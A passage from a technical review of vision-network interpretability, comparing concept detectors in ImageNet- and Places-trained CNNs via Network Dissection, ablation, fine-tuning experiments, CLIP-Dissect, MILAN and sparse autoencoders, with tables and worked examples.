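In principle, the rotation doesn't affect accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated features. They froze a Places365 AlexNet up to pool5 and retrained the layers above from new random weights, once with pool5 rotated and once without:

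| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained, pool5 not rotated | 51.9% |
| Retrained, pool5 rotated | 51.7% |

Two layers can therefore hold the same information and have very different detector counts. The ImageNet AlexNet has detectors for 21 kinds of object, and the Places AlexNet has detectors for 40. We can't determine from the count alone whether the ImageNet network contains less information about objects or spreads it over more units.

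Other choices in training affect the count too. The researchers trained several versions of the Places205 AlexNet:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starts | About 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

*Dropout* randomly switches off units during training, and the original AlexNet uses it in its fully connected layers. *Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's values during training to keep them in a similar range. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its features as it learns, which would have much the same effect as rotating them afterwards.

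The researchers don't report any repeat runs for ImageNet. Given the batch normalisation result, comparing ImageNet and Places is fair only if both networks were trained the same way.

The length of training also affects which detectors appear. In the Places205 AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the dataset. The labels of some units changed during training. For example, one unit detected roads before it detected cars.

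Bau and colleagues also compared AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as the Places365 network. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. The researchers take this as a sign that units represent whatever the task requires. A simpler explanation is that the network's input had no colour, so no unit could respond to colour directly. Either way, the result is a good check on the method, which didn't report detectors where there shouldn't be any.

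Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to write captions for everyday photographs, and many object detectors emerged, so scene labels aren't necessary for them. This fits the idea that photographs with several smallish objects encourage object detectors, whatever the labels. But captions also name objects, so they could also explain the result.

### Whether the network uses its detectors

A unit could match a concept without mattering to the network's answers. The 2020 study of a Places365 VGG-16 by Bau and colleagues looked at both questions. They changed the method in several ways:

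- The images came from the Places365 validation set.
- A segmentation model, trained on ADE20K to outline objects and parts, replaced the human outlines.
- The mask covered the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, which raises the upper limit on a concept's area from 12.5% to 25%.

In conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units in conv5_1, two layers earlier, matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. The count of 51 can't be compared with the 2017 counts because the images, vocabulary and threshold all differ. The segmentation model's average IoU on objects was also only 23.4%, so some mismatches between units and concepts may be segmentation errors.

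As the ski resort test showed, removing a scene's 20 most important units left the network little better than guessing at recognising that scene. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%. Across all 365 scenes, each tested with its own 20 units, the average loss was 3.6 percentage points. But the 20 units kept for ski resorts were nearly useless for other scenes, and with only those left, accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes was 2.1%.

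They also made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where there were no such things. This is what we would expect if the network recognises scenes through these units.

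The 2018 study *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* removed units from AlexNets and ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet or Places365. In the Places365 AlexNet, removing a single bed unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one scene by over 10 points. In the ImageNet AlexNet, removing a wheel unit reduced accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part, which fits the finding that object networks rely on parts.

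In a further check on the rotation result, the same study found that removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in ResNet-18's layer4. The alignment of concepts with units therefore matters for how the network classifies images, as well as for how easily we can label its units.

These experiments show that networks depend on particular units, but not that each unit's label is correct. A "bed" unit might respond to pillows or blankets and still be essential for recognizing bedrooms. The experiments also don't settle whether Places networks have more object detectors than ImageNet networks, because the VGG-16 study removed units only from a Places network and the 2018 study didn't count detectors by dataset.

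### Does Broden favour Places?

The main objection to the counts is that Broden resembles Places more than it resembles ImageNet. All its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE20K, a dataset of scene photographs. The 468 scene concepts clearly help a network trained on scenes when the count includes all categories. The object counts in the table above avoid that problem, but Broden could still favour Places in two ways.

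The number of unique detectors depends partly on the vocabulary of the labels. Broden has the label "dog" but not ImageNet's 120 breeds. If an ImageNet network has separate units for beagles, poodles and huskies, they count as one unique detector, while a lamp unit and a bed unit in a Places network count as two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap so little with the broader concept "chair" that it doesn't count as a detector at all.

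The images also limit which detectors can be counted. Each unit's mask covers 0.5% of positions, however rarely the unit's preferred object appears. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to beagles, and beagles cover 0.005% of Broden's pixels. At least 99% of the unit's mask must then lie on something else, so its IoU for "beagle" is at most 0.01. Fixing this would require many more pictures of dogs in Broden as well as breed names in the vocabulary.

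This could explain all of the difference between the ResNets. The Places network is only nine objects ahead, and splitting "dog" into a few breeds could close the gap. The ImageNet network already has more detectors in total.

Broden's vocabulary can't fully explain the difference between the AlexNets. Grouping dog breeds under one label lowers the unique count but not the total, since every dog unit still counts as a detector. The Places AlexNet also leads on the total, 81 to 49. For the vocabulary to explain that lead, about 30 units in the ImageNet network would have to detect objects that are missing from Broden or rare in it.

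The 2014 hand labelling by Zhou and colleagues makes it less likely that Broden's limitations explain the Places AlexNet's lead. It had neither Broden's fixed vocabulary nor its shortage of ImageNet-style pictures, and it counted units rather than different objects, but the Places AlexNet still came out ahead. The two methods have different weaknesses and give the same direction for AlexNet, though neither reliably measures the size of the difference. The 2014 study has no matching comparison of ResNets.

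A later set of human descriptions does include ResNets. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people each wrote a sentence about the 15 images that activated a unit most, for some 20,000 units in seven networks. The study didn't count detectors, but it did report how many different words people used for each layer. The last column here is calculated from the study's figures:

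| Layer | Training data | Different words | Average words per description | Different words per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | ImageNet | 693 | 5.5 | 16 |
| AlexNet conv5 | Places365 | 486 | 4.1 | 15 |
| ResNet-152 layer4 | ImageNet | 1,728 | 4.6 | 6 |
| ResNet-152 layer4 | Places365 | 1,970 | 5.3 | 6 |

If Places networks detect a wider range of things, people might use more different words to describe their units. They did for the ResNets, but for the AlexNets they used more for the ImageNet network. In both pairs, the network with more different words also has longer descriptions, and the variety per 100 words is nearly the same. This test therefore doesn't support a general advantage for Places, but it is a rough one. A description such as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" uses many words for a unit that detects nothing in particular. The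 two AlexNets also differ slightly in design, with 256 units in conv4 for ImageNet and 384 for Places365.

The same study compared Network Dissection's labels with the human descriptions and found a slightly better match for the ImageNet networks than for the Places networks. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where higher is better, the scores were 0.24 against 0.21 for the AlexNets and 0.25 against 0.22 for the ResNets. A vocabulary that suited Places networks better should have produced the opposite result, so this is mild evidence against a strong bias. However, the labels came from a newer version of the method with a larger vocabulary, so the result doesn't rule out a bias in Broden itself.

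The human descriptions are also an unreliable standard. On the same kind of score, people describing the same unit agreed at only 0.25 for the ImageNet AlexNet and 0.27 for the Places AlexNet, and at 0.21 and 0.17 for the corresponding ResNets. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which used the descriptions to test a newer labelling method, also found them noisy and inconsistent. Differences of 0.03 between datasets are smaller than the variation in how well people agree, so they don't show whether Broden favours Places.

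## What happens to units when a network is retrained on the other dataset

Each unit keeps its number during fine-tuning, so researchers can follow a single unit from one dataset to the other, which they can't do with two separately trained networks. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, giving each a new classifier. They ran Network Dissection on conv5 at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

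### About half the labels stay the same

Compared with training from scratch, pretraining helped both networks learn their new task faster but made little difference to their final accuracy. The small difference in accuracy makes sense when the new dataset has more than a million images.

After retraining from ImageNet to Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units had the same label as before. In the other direction, 135 did. For the 117 units whose label changed on the way to Places365, Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts and sorted the pairs by what they had in common:

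| Old and new concept | Units | Share of all 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 139 | 54% |
| Similar shape | 47 | 18% |
| Similar texture | 31 | 12% |
| Similar colour | 18 | 7% |
| Similar type of object | 13 | 5% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 3% |

At face value, 248 of the 256 units kept their old concept or moved to a visually related one. The researchers don't give a breakdown for the 121 units that changed when the network was retrained in the other direction.

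The number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising during retraining on Places365, while it slowly fell during retraining on ImageNet. Differences between two separately trained networks could come partly from their random starts, but these changes happened within each network after its training data was switched. The dataset is therefore the most likely cause, although these counts also depend on Broden and so share any bias it has towards Places.

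Zhou and colleagues don't explain the early fall. One plausible cause is the new classifier, whose weights are untrained at first. The error signals it sends back to conv5 are therefore mostly unrelated to what the units detect, and they could damage old detectors before new ones form. The slow fall during retraining on ImageNet is easier to explain, because several units became dog detectors. If a lamp unit and a bed unit both turn into dog units, the layer may lose detectors for two kinds of object and gain them for at most one.

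### From white dogs to waterfalls

The researchers followed some units through the checkpoints:

| Unit | Retraining | Labels over time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ImageNet to Places365 | white dog, white, crystalline, waterfall |
| 136 | ImageNet to Places365 | dog, horse |
| 144 | ImageNet to Places365 | dog, cow |
| Number not given | ImageNet to Places365 | green, baseball field |
| 132 | Places365 to ImageNet | hair, dog |

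The baseball field unit comes from the shorter workshop paper, where Zhou and colleagues also describe units that came to detect ears and dogs' heads after retraining on ImageNet.

Places365 labels scenes rather than animals, but its scenes include pastures and corrals, where horses and cows often appear. A unit that already responds to a furry body on four legs needs little change to become a horse detector. The baseball field unit presumably kept responding to green and came to respond most to the green of a playing field.

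Unit 15 changed less directly, from an object label to a colour, then a texture ("crystalline" is one of Broden's texture words), and finally another object. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units become texture or material detectors before they become object detectors in the Places205 AlexNet they trained from scratch. One unit in that network detected snowy mountains as early as step 2,446, and another detected roads before it detected aeroplanes. Perhaps units pass through a colour or texture more often when they have an old concept to lose, but a single unit is weak evidence for that.

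Unit 132 changed from hair to dog early in retraining, while unit 15 switched labels several times before it settled. The make-up of the datasets may explain the difference. ImageNet's classes include so many dog breeds that roughly one training image in eight shows a dog, while waterfalls are only one of 365 classes in Places365. Training therefore pushes units towards dogs far more often than towards waterfalls.

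### Why training would reuse an existing pattern

Reuse follows from how training changes a unit's weights. At each position in the image, a conv5 unit receives a list of values *x* from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and sets negative results to zero:

*a* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

Training changes the weights to reduce the network's error *E*. For one position, the change is

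Δ*w* = −η (∂*E*/∂*a*) *x* if *a* > 0, and 0 otherwise

where η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each step. The term ∂*E*/∂*a* measures how the error would change if the unit were slightly more active. If more activity would help, the weights move towards *x*, and the unit responds more strongly to similar patches in future.

The condition *a* > 0 matters most here because a patch that doesn't activate the unit has no effect on its weights. The unit can therefore learn only from things it already responds to at least weakly. For example, a red brick wall doesn't change the weights of a white-dog unit, but a waterfall does if the white water activates the unit a little.

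A hypothetical unit has three inputs, for white, fur and streaks, and a constant of −0.3. A white dog has white and fur, a waterfall has white and streaks, and a brick wall has none of the three. Suppose greater activity on waterfalls helps the network classify scenes, so each training step adds 0.1 to the weights for white and streaks. The new dataset has hardly any dogs, so the weight for fur stays the same.

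| Steps | Weights (white, fur, streaks) | White dog | Waterfall | Brick wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

The unit starts as a dog unit and ends as a waterfall unit. After six steps, it responds equally to dogs and waterfalls, and the best label might well be "white". This is close to what happened to unit 15, although the real unit has many more inputs and the layers below it could change at the same time.

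A unit can get a new label without losing its old response. In the example, the unit keeps responding to white dogs throughout retraining, and its activation for them more than doubles. Its label changes only because waterfalls come to activate it more strongly.

The same rule could also explain why some units kept their labels even if the retrained network doesn't use them. If an ImageNet unit responds only to something that rarely appears in Places365, few images activate it, so its weights barely change and it keeps its label. We therefore can't tell from the 139 unchanged labels how many of those units the retrained network uses. Removing each unit and measuring the loss of accuracy would help to identify them.

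Faster learning doesn't show that the network reused its conv5 units. Zhou and colleagues attribute the speed to feature reuse, and they are probably right, but the reused features could be mainly the edge and colour filters in the early layers. The network might have learned just as fast with conv5 reset to random weights.

### Could so many labels match by chance?

If a unit's new label had nothing to do with its old one, some labels would still match. The expected share of matches is

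Σ *p*(*c*) *q*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of units with label *c* before retraining, *q*(*c*) is the share afterwards, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose that both before and after, five common labels cover 8% of the units each and sixty rare labels cover 1% each. The expected share is then

5 × 0.08 × 0.08 + 60 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.038

or about 10 units out of 256. For chance to produce 139 matches, a single label would have to cover roughly 74% of the units both times. Conv5 is far more varied than that, since the 49 object detectors in the ImageNet AlexNet already cover 21 kinds of object. Chance can't explain the result, so the retrained network clearly inherited something from the original.

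The new dataset's share of the change is harder to work out, because labels can also change when a network continues training on its original data. Suppose an AlexNet given the same amount of extra training on ImageNet would keep 95% of its labels, or 243. The switch to Places365 would then account for 104 of the changed labels. If the network would keep only 60%, or 154, the switch would account for 15.

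Zhou and colleagues didn't report such a control, although one of their runs could have provided it for scenes. They trained a Places205 AlexNet for 3,000,000 steps, ten times as long as their standard version. They published detector counts during this run and followed six units through training, but they didn't give the share of units whose label stayed the same between step 300,000 and the end. Resampling the test images would provide another baseline by showing how often labels change when the weights stay fixed.

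With one run in each direction, the difference between 139 and 135 is too small to be meaningful. Even if each unit independently had a 54% chance of keeping its label, the number of units keeping their labels would typically vary by about 8 from run to run.

The experiment also covers only AlexNet. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors, and ResNets use it throughout, so ResNet units might be less likely to keep their labels during fine-tuning.

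### Labels below the cut-off, and labels that look alike

A unit counts as a detector only if its IoU is above 0.04, but every unit has a best-matching concept, however poor the match. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released records each unit's top concept in every category, along with its score, and applies the cut-off only when it counts detectors.

The 139 unchanged units and the 117 changed ones add up to 256, so Zhou and colleagues put every conv5 unit in one group or the other. Some of these units almost certainly fall below the method's cut-off for detecting a concept, since even in the Places205 AlexNet people could interpret only 194 of the 256. The 139 units counted as keeping their concept therefore probably include some that never met the cut-off for it.

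This matters because the figure of 54% could hide very different rates for real detectors. Suppose 130 of the 256 units pass the cut-off before retraining. Both rows below give the published total:

| Detectors that keep their label | Other units that keep their label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 117 of 130 (90%) | 22 of 126 (17%) | 139 |
| 65 of 130 (50%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 139 |

In the top row, retraining leaves nearly all the real detectors unchanged, and most of the changes are in units with weak labels. In the bottom row, half the detectors change. The top row is probably closer to the truth, since a weak label is likely to change easily because other labels score almost as well, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

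The sorting of the 117 changed labels needs a control too. Two concepts picked at random may share a shape, a texture, a colour or a type of object. If a random pair had an independent 30% chance of sharing each of these, 76% of random pairs would share at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Zhou and colleagues found a similarity in 109 of the 117 pairs, or 93%, which is higher than 76% but less impressive than it would seem without that comparison. A fair test would mix the real pairs with shuffled ones, in which the old and new concepts come from different units, and ask judges who don't know which pairs are real to look for similarities.

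Labels are also a crude way to track a unit. A unit could keep the label "dog" even if it responded to close-ups of terriers before retraining and to distant dogs on a lawn afterwards. A unit whose two best concepts have nearly equal scores can change its label while its behaviour hardly changes. To avoid both problems, one could run the same images through the old and new networks, mark the 0.5% of positions where the unit responds most strongly in each, and compute the IoU between the two masks. Two unrelated masks of this size would have an IoU of about 0.0025, so even modest reuse would stand out.

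### Which Places networks began as ImageNet networks

Inherited units can also affect comparisons that aren't meant to study fine-tuning. This may have happened with the Places365 ResNet-152, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned in 2016 but Bau and colleagues described in 2017 as trained from scratch.

Both statements could be true, because there are two such networks. The official code repository, CSAILVision's *Release of Places365-CNNs* (2016), offers these versions (Caffe, Torch and PyTorch are software packages for training networks):

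| Places365 network | Starting weights |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 (Caffe) | Random |
| ResNet-152 (Caffe) | ImageNet ResNet-152 |
| ResNet-152 (Torch) | Random |
| ResNet-50 (Torch) | Random |
| AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 (PyTorch) | Not stated |

The entry for the Caffe AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 comes from the 2016 paper, and the rest comes from the repository. The repository's example training command for the PyTorch networks doesn't include any starting weights, which suggests but doesn't prove that training started from random weights.

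The two ResNet-152s are almost equally accurate. The fine-tuned network has the correct scene among its top five predictions for 85.08% of validation images, compared with 84.98% for the network trained from scratch.

The Places365 ResNet units on the project's web page very likely come from the fine-tuned network, despite the paper's statement. Bau and colleagues label those units "res5c", and their released code uses that name for the last convolutional layer of one of its two Places365 ResNets. The layer has the same name in the ImageNet ResNet-152, while the code uses a different name for it in the Torch network. We still can't be sure which network produced the published count of 84 unique object detectors, because the code gives both networks the display name "ResNet152-Places365", which would appear on a chart of either.

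If the Places ResNet was the fine-tuned one, its comparison with the ImageNet ResNet is hard to interpret. Suppose it kept detectors for 60 of the ImageNet network's 75 kinds of object and gained detectors for 24 more from scenes, for a total of 84. A ResNet trained only on Places might detect fewer kinds, because it would have to develop those 60 without ImageNet, or more, because inherited detectors wouldn't occupy any of its units. The lead of nine kinds therefore wouldn't measure the effect of scene training alone. Inherited features would also make the two networks look more alike than if each had started from random weights.

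A Places network can develop some ImageNet-like units without inheriting them from ImageNet training. The project page shows a dog unit with an IoU of 0.216 in the Places365 ResNet, but it also shows dog units with IoUs of 0.203 and 0.205 in the Places365 versions of GoogLeNet and VGG, which Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch. Inheritance doesn't affect the AlexNet counts, so they remain the cleaner evidence that Places networks develop more object detectors.

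Anyone with the weights of two networks can check whether one started from the other's weights by comparing their first-layer filters. Filters with the same number should look unrelated if the networks were trained from separate random starts, so if many of them match, one network almost certainly started from the other's weights.

### Do newer networks reuse their features too?

Recent work on adaptation mostly studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters over the image. A single unit in these networks often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for clearer features. This small extra network learns to turn a layer's values into a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original values from that list. Each entry,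 or *latent*, is a weighted mix of units, and researchers describe it by the images that activate it most.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, applied this to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Their autoencoder turned the 768 values for each patch in the second-to-last block into 49,152 latents. They then adapted CLIP to 11 classification datasets and counted which latents were among the most active for each class before and after. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

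| Dataset | Active before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 11.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 68.7% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

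On the flower dataset, accuracy rose by 32 points while the most active latents hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes, with satellite images as the main exception. The latent counts are averages per class.

This result is weaker evidence for reuse than it looks, because the method of adaptation makes reuse very likely. The method freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains only a few extra inputs, so the network has little opportunity to build new features. The autoencoder also learned its latents from the original CLIP, so it might have no latent for a feature that appeared later. Zhou and colleagues let the weights change, so their experiment is a harder test of reuse. Lim and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work.

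*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) changes the network's weights but penalizes adding or removing latents. Under this penalty, the network kept most of its latents and changed their strength. In one example, it corrected its answer by strengthening a "pirate ship" latent and weakening, but not losing, a "schooner" latent. A network can therefore adapt largely by adjusting the strength of features it already has, though this doesn't show how often it would do so without the penalty.

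*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), the closest recent parallel to the AlexNet experiment, compares the dominant directions in a network's weights before and after full fine-tuning. A similarity score near 1 means the directions stayed much the same, which indicates reuse. General vision networks scored close to 1, while networks built for satellite images averaged only about 0.54 to 0.55 when fine-tuned on satellite tasks. The two groups had different benchmarks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that reuse depends on the network and the task.

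A high score also doesn't guarantee that individual units keep their labels, because the dominant directions could span the same space while the features rotate within it. Bau and colleagues showed that a rotation can remove many detectors. The 2026 result supports reuse of a whole layer, but the 2017 labels describe single units.

According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of what pruning does to a vision transformer, differences between latents can come from how well each autoencoder fits its network. The study checks this with a second autoencoder trained on the same unpruned network. Both autoencoders gave a discriminability score of 0.687, so retraining the autoencoder doesn't explain why the latents of fine-tuned and pruned networks scored lower.

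Features can also move between layers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tracks latents through the training of a vision transformer and records the layer in which each is easiest to detect. Many moved early in training, more often to earlier layers than to later ones, and fewer moved as training went on. The transformer was trained in the ordinary way, not fine-tuned. If something similar happens when an AlexNet switches datasets, a dog detector that disappears from conv5 might still exist in conv4, where Zhou and colleagues didn't look.

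## Free-text labels for the layer before the classifier

Network Dissection can label a unit only with a concept that someone has outlined in its image dataset. Two methods from 2022 work without outlines. CLIP-Dissect picks a word from any list it is given, and MILAN writes a short description. Both can label units in layer4 of a ResNet, the last layer of features before the classifier, where the training labels should affect single units most clearly.

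### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

CLIP can turn either a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a picture gets a list similar to that of a text describing it. CLIP-Dissect uses this in place of human outlines. Oikarinen and Weng describe three steps:

1. Choose a set of images and a list of words. For each image and each word, multiply CLIP's two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This fills a table with one row per image and one column per word, in which a high value means that the word suits the image.
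2. Run the same images through the network under study. For each image, average the unit's activation map into a single number. Together, these numbers form the unit's activation vector.
3. Compare the activation vector with each column of the table, and give the unit the word that matches best.

The comparison rule in step 3 matters a lot. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. The best rule picked the right name for 95.0% of the units. Cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers, did so for only 15.9%, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

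That rule is a variant of *weighted pointwise mutual information*:

score(*t*) = log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*)

Here *B* is the set of images that activate the unit most, *p*(*t* | *B*) is the probability that the word *t* fits all of them, and *p*(*t*) is the average of that probability over all the units in the layer. The number λ controls how strongly the score penalises words that fit many units. For each image in *B*, the method converts CLIP's values into probabilities that add up to 1 over the word list. It then multiplies the probabilities of *t* for all the images to get *p*(*t* | *B*).

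Suppose *B* has three images, and each gives "room" a share of 0.3 and "attic" a share of 0.2. On fit alone, "room" would win. But suppose a third of the units in the layer fit "room" just as well, while only one in twenty fits "attic" just as well, and the others don't fit at all. With λ = 1, the scores are:

| Word | Fit to this unit | Average fit over the layer | Ratio | Score (log of the ratio) |
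|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 0.027 | 0.009 | 3 | 1.1 |
| attic | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 20 | 3.0 |

The unit is labelled "attic" because that label is more distinctive than "room". If half the units in the layer fitted "attic", its ratio would drop to 2 and the label would be "room". A unit's label therefore depends partly on the other units in its layer. In an ImageNet network with many dog units, the penalty should favour rarer labels over "dog", so two identical units could get different labels in an ImageNet network and a Places network.

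SoftWPMI, the variant that Oikarinen and Weng use, gives each of the 100 most activating images a probability of belonging in *B*, from 0.998 for the top image down to 0.97 for the hundredth. If every image were counted as certain to belong, a single odd picture with a share near zero could rule out a word that fits the other 99.

CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection on the final layer of a Places365 ResNet-18. Broden has a matching word for 267 of the 365 scene classes. Using Broden's images and words, CLIP-Dissect found the right word for 58% of the units for those classes and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection had access to the human labels. A disadvantage of CLIP-Dissect is that it averages each activation map before making comparisons, so it doesn't use the position of the activation. For example, it labelled an early unit in an ImageNet ResNet-152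 "zebra" when the unit probably detects stripes.

### Attics, buses and lizards in layer4

The clearest labels in layer4 of the Places365 ResNet-18 include "attic", "auditorium", "bathroom", "buses" and "kayaking". The first three are also names of Places365 classes. Some of the others are more specific than Network Dissection's labels, such as "kayaking" instead of "water".

Oikarinen and Weng point to units for "graduating" and "nursery" in the later layers of the ImageNet ResNet-50. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) also ran CLIP-Dissect on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The labels for its last layer of features include lizard, turtle, dogs, fountains and stereo.

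The ImageNet network also provides some direct evidence that layer4 units follow the training labels. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 layer4 units. Oikarinen and Weng found that units tend to have higher weights for classes whose names are more similar to the units' labels. The correlation between weight and similarity is only 0.12 over all two million weights, but rises to 0.26 for the 50,000 largest. In the examples they show, the three units with the highest weights for a class already seem to detect that class.

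An ImageNet vision transformer fits this pattern less well. The units that were easiest to label got place labels, such as "kitchens" and "highways", although the network was trained on object labels. These units may respond to whole scenes, but CLIP-Dissect chooses labels based on whole images, so a unit that responds to cookers and sinks could also be labelled "kitchens".

The Places365 ResNet-18 and the ImageNet ResNet-50 appear together in many later papers, but they are a poor pair for studying the effect of the training data. They differ in depth and width as well as in dataset:

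| | ResNet-18, Places365 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Units in layer4 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Share of layer4 labels that fit, by two raters | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Crowd workers' rating of layer4 labels, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.50 |
| Units whose label score passes a cut-off | 69.7% | 77.8% |

The ResNet-50 has four times as many units, so it can have a separate unit for each of many narrow things, whatever its training data. The three measures of label quality also differ on which network is easier to label. The two raters judged 50 random units per layer and gave half marks to doubtful labels. The crowd workers judged 200 and gave even randomly chosen words an average of 2.61, so the gap of 0.21 between the networks is small compared with the noise in these ratings.

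All the ratings are based on the ten images that activate a unit most. When Oikarinen and Weng drew images from further down the range, the labels still tended to fit the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% bore little relation to the labels. Colour labels continued to fit better than object and scene labels.

### A captioner that learned from people's descriptions

MILAN produces whole phrases instead of single words. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the researchers trained it on descriptions of units that they had collected from people. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and generates 50 likely descriptions. It then chooses among them with the same kind of score as CLIP-Dissect. MILAN's version penalizes descriptions that people would write for almost any unit, with a λ of 0.2.

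Because people described units from both ImageNet and Places networks, the researchers could train MILAN on one group and test it on the other. They measured how close its phrases came in meaning to what people had written:

| Trained on | Tested on | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Units of ImageNet networks | Units of Places networks | 0.30 |
| Units of Places networks | Units of ImageNet networks | 0.33 |

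For comparison, they also trained MILAN on 90% of one network's units and tested it on the rest. For the four classifiers, they ran a further test in which MILAN learned from every network except the one under test:

| Network under test | Trained on the same network | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.35 |
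| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.49 | |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 0.52 | |

The same-network scores, weighted by each network's number of units, average 0.42 for the Places networks and 0.41 for the ImageNet networks. Switching datasets therefore lowers the score by about 0.12 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. The change of dataset may not explain the whole drop. The Places AlexNet's score fell by 0.10 merely because MILAN hadn't been trained on that network, although it had been trained on other Places networks.

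The figures of 0.30 and 0.33 also combine results from classifiers with results from BigGAN, which generates images instead of classifying them. BigGAN supplies nearly half of the test units in the first direction and over 40% in the second.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean a better description. By this measure, MILAN agrees with people better than they agree with each other, probably because its descriptions are vague. The version trained on ImageNet units used only 271 different words to describe the 10,272 units of the Places networks, in phrases that averaged 2.2 words.

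In one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, from the Places365 ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect labels a unit "buses", while the version of MILAN trained on ImageNet units labels it "vehicles". In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the version trained on Places units has trouble labeling spider units, probably because people describing Places networks seldom wrote about spiders, so MILAN had little chance to learn the word. An auditor who used only the Places version might conclude that an ImageNet network has no spider units.

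Both versions of MILAN depend on ImageNet, because they encode images with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed while MILAN learns to describe units. The "Places" version therefore combines a Places vocabulary with ImageNet features.

### Changing only the faces

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* also includes a much cleaner test of the effect of training data than comparing ImageNet with Places. Another group had released a copy of ImageNet with people's faces blurred, along with 12 networks trained on it. The paper compares these with networks of the same 12 designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. The classes and nearly all the pixels are the same, so the blurring is the main difference in the data.

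They ran MILAN on the same units in each pair, using only unblurred test images, and searched its descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". They then checked every match by eye. The ordinary networks had 213 units for human faces, and the networks trained on blurred faces had 142, a third fewer.

Because the test images, vocabulary and labelling tool were the same for both sets of networks, the drop must come from the networks themselves. Random starting weights are a less likely explanation because there are twelve pairs. The main remaining doubt is that different groups trained the two sets, possibly with slightly different settings.

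Surprisingly, 142 face units remain in networks trained on images with human faces blurred. Several even seem to respond most strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The networks could have learned something about faces from animals, which weren't blurred, or from people's hair and the outline of the head. A unit's response to a face therefore doesn't prove that its network was trained on clear human faces.

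### INVERT and LINE

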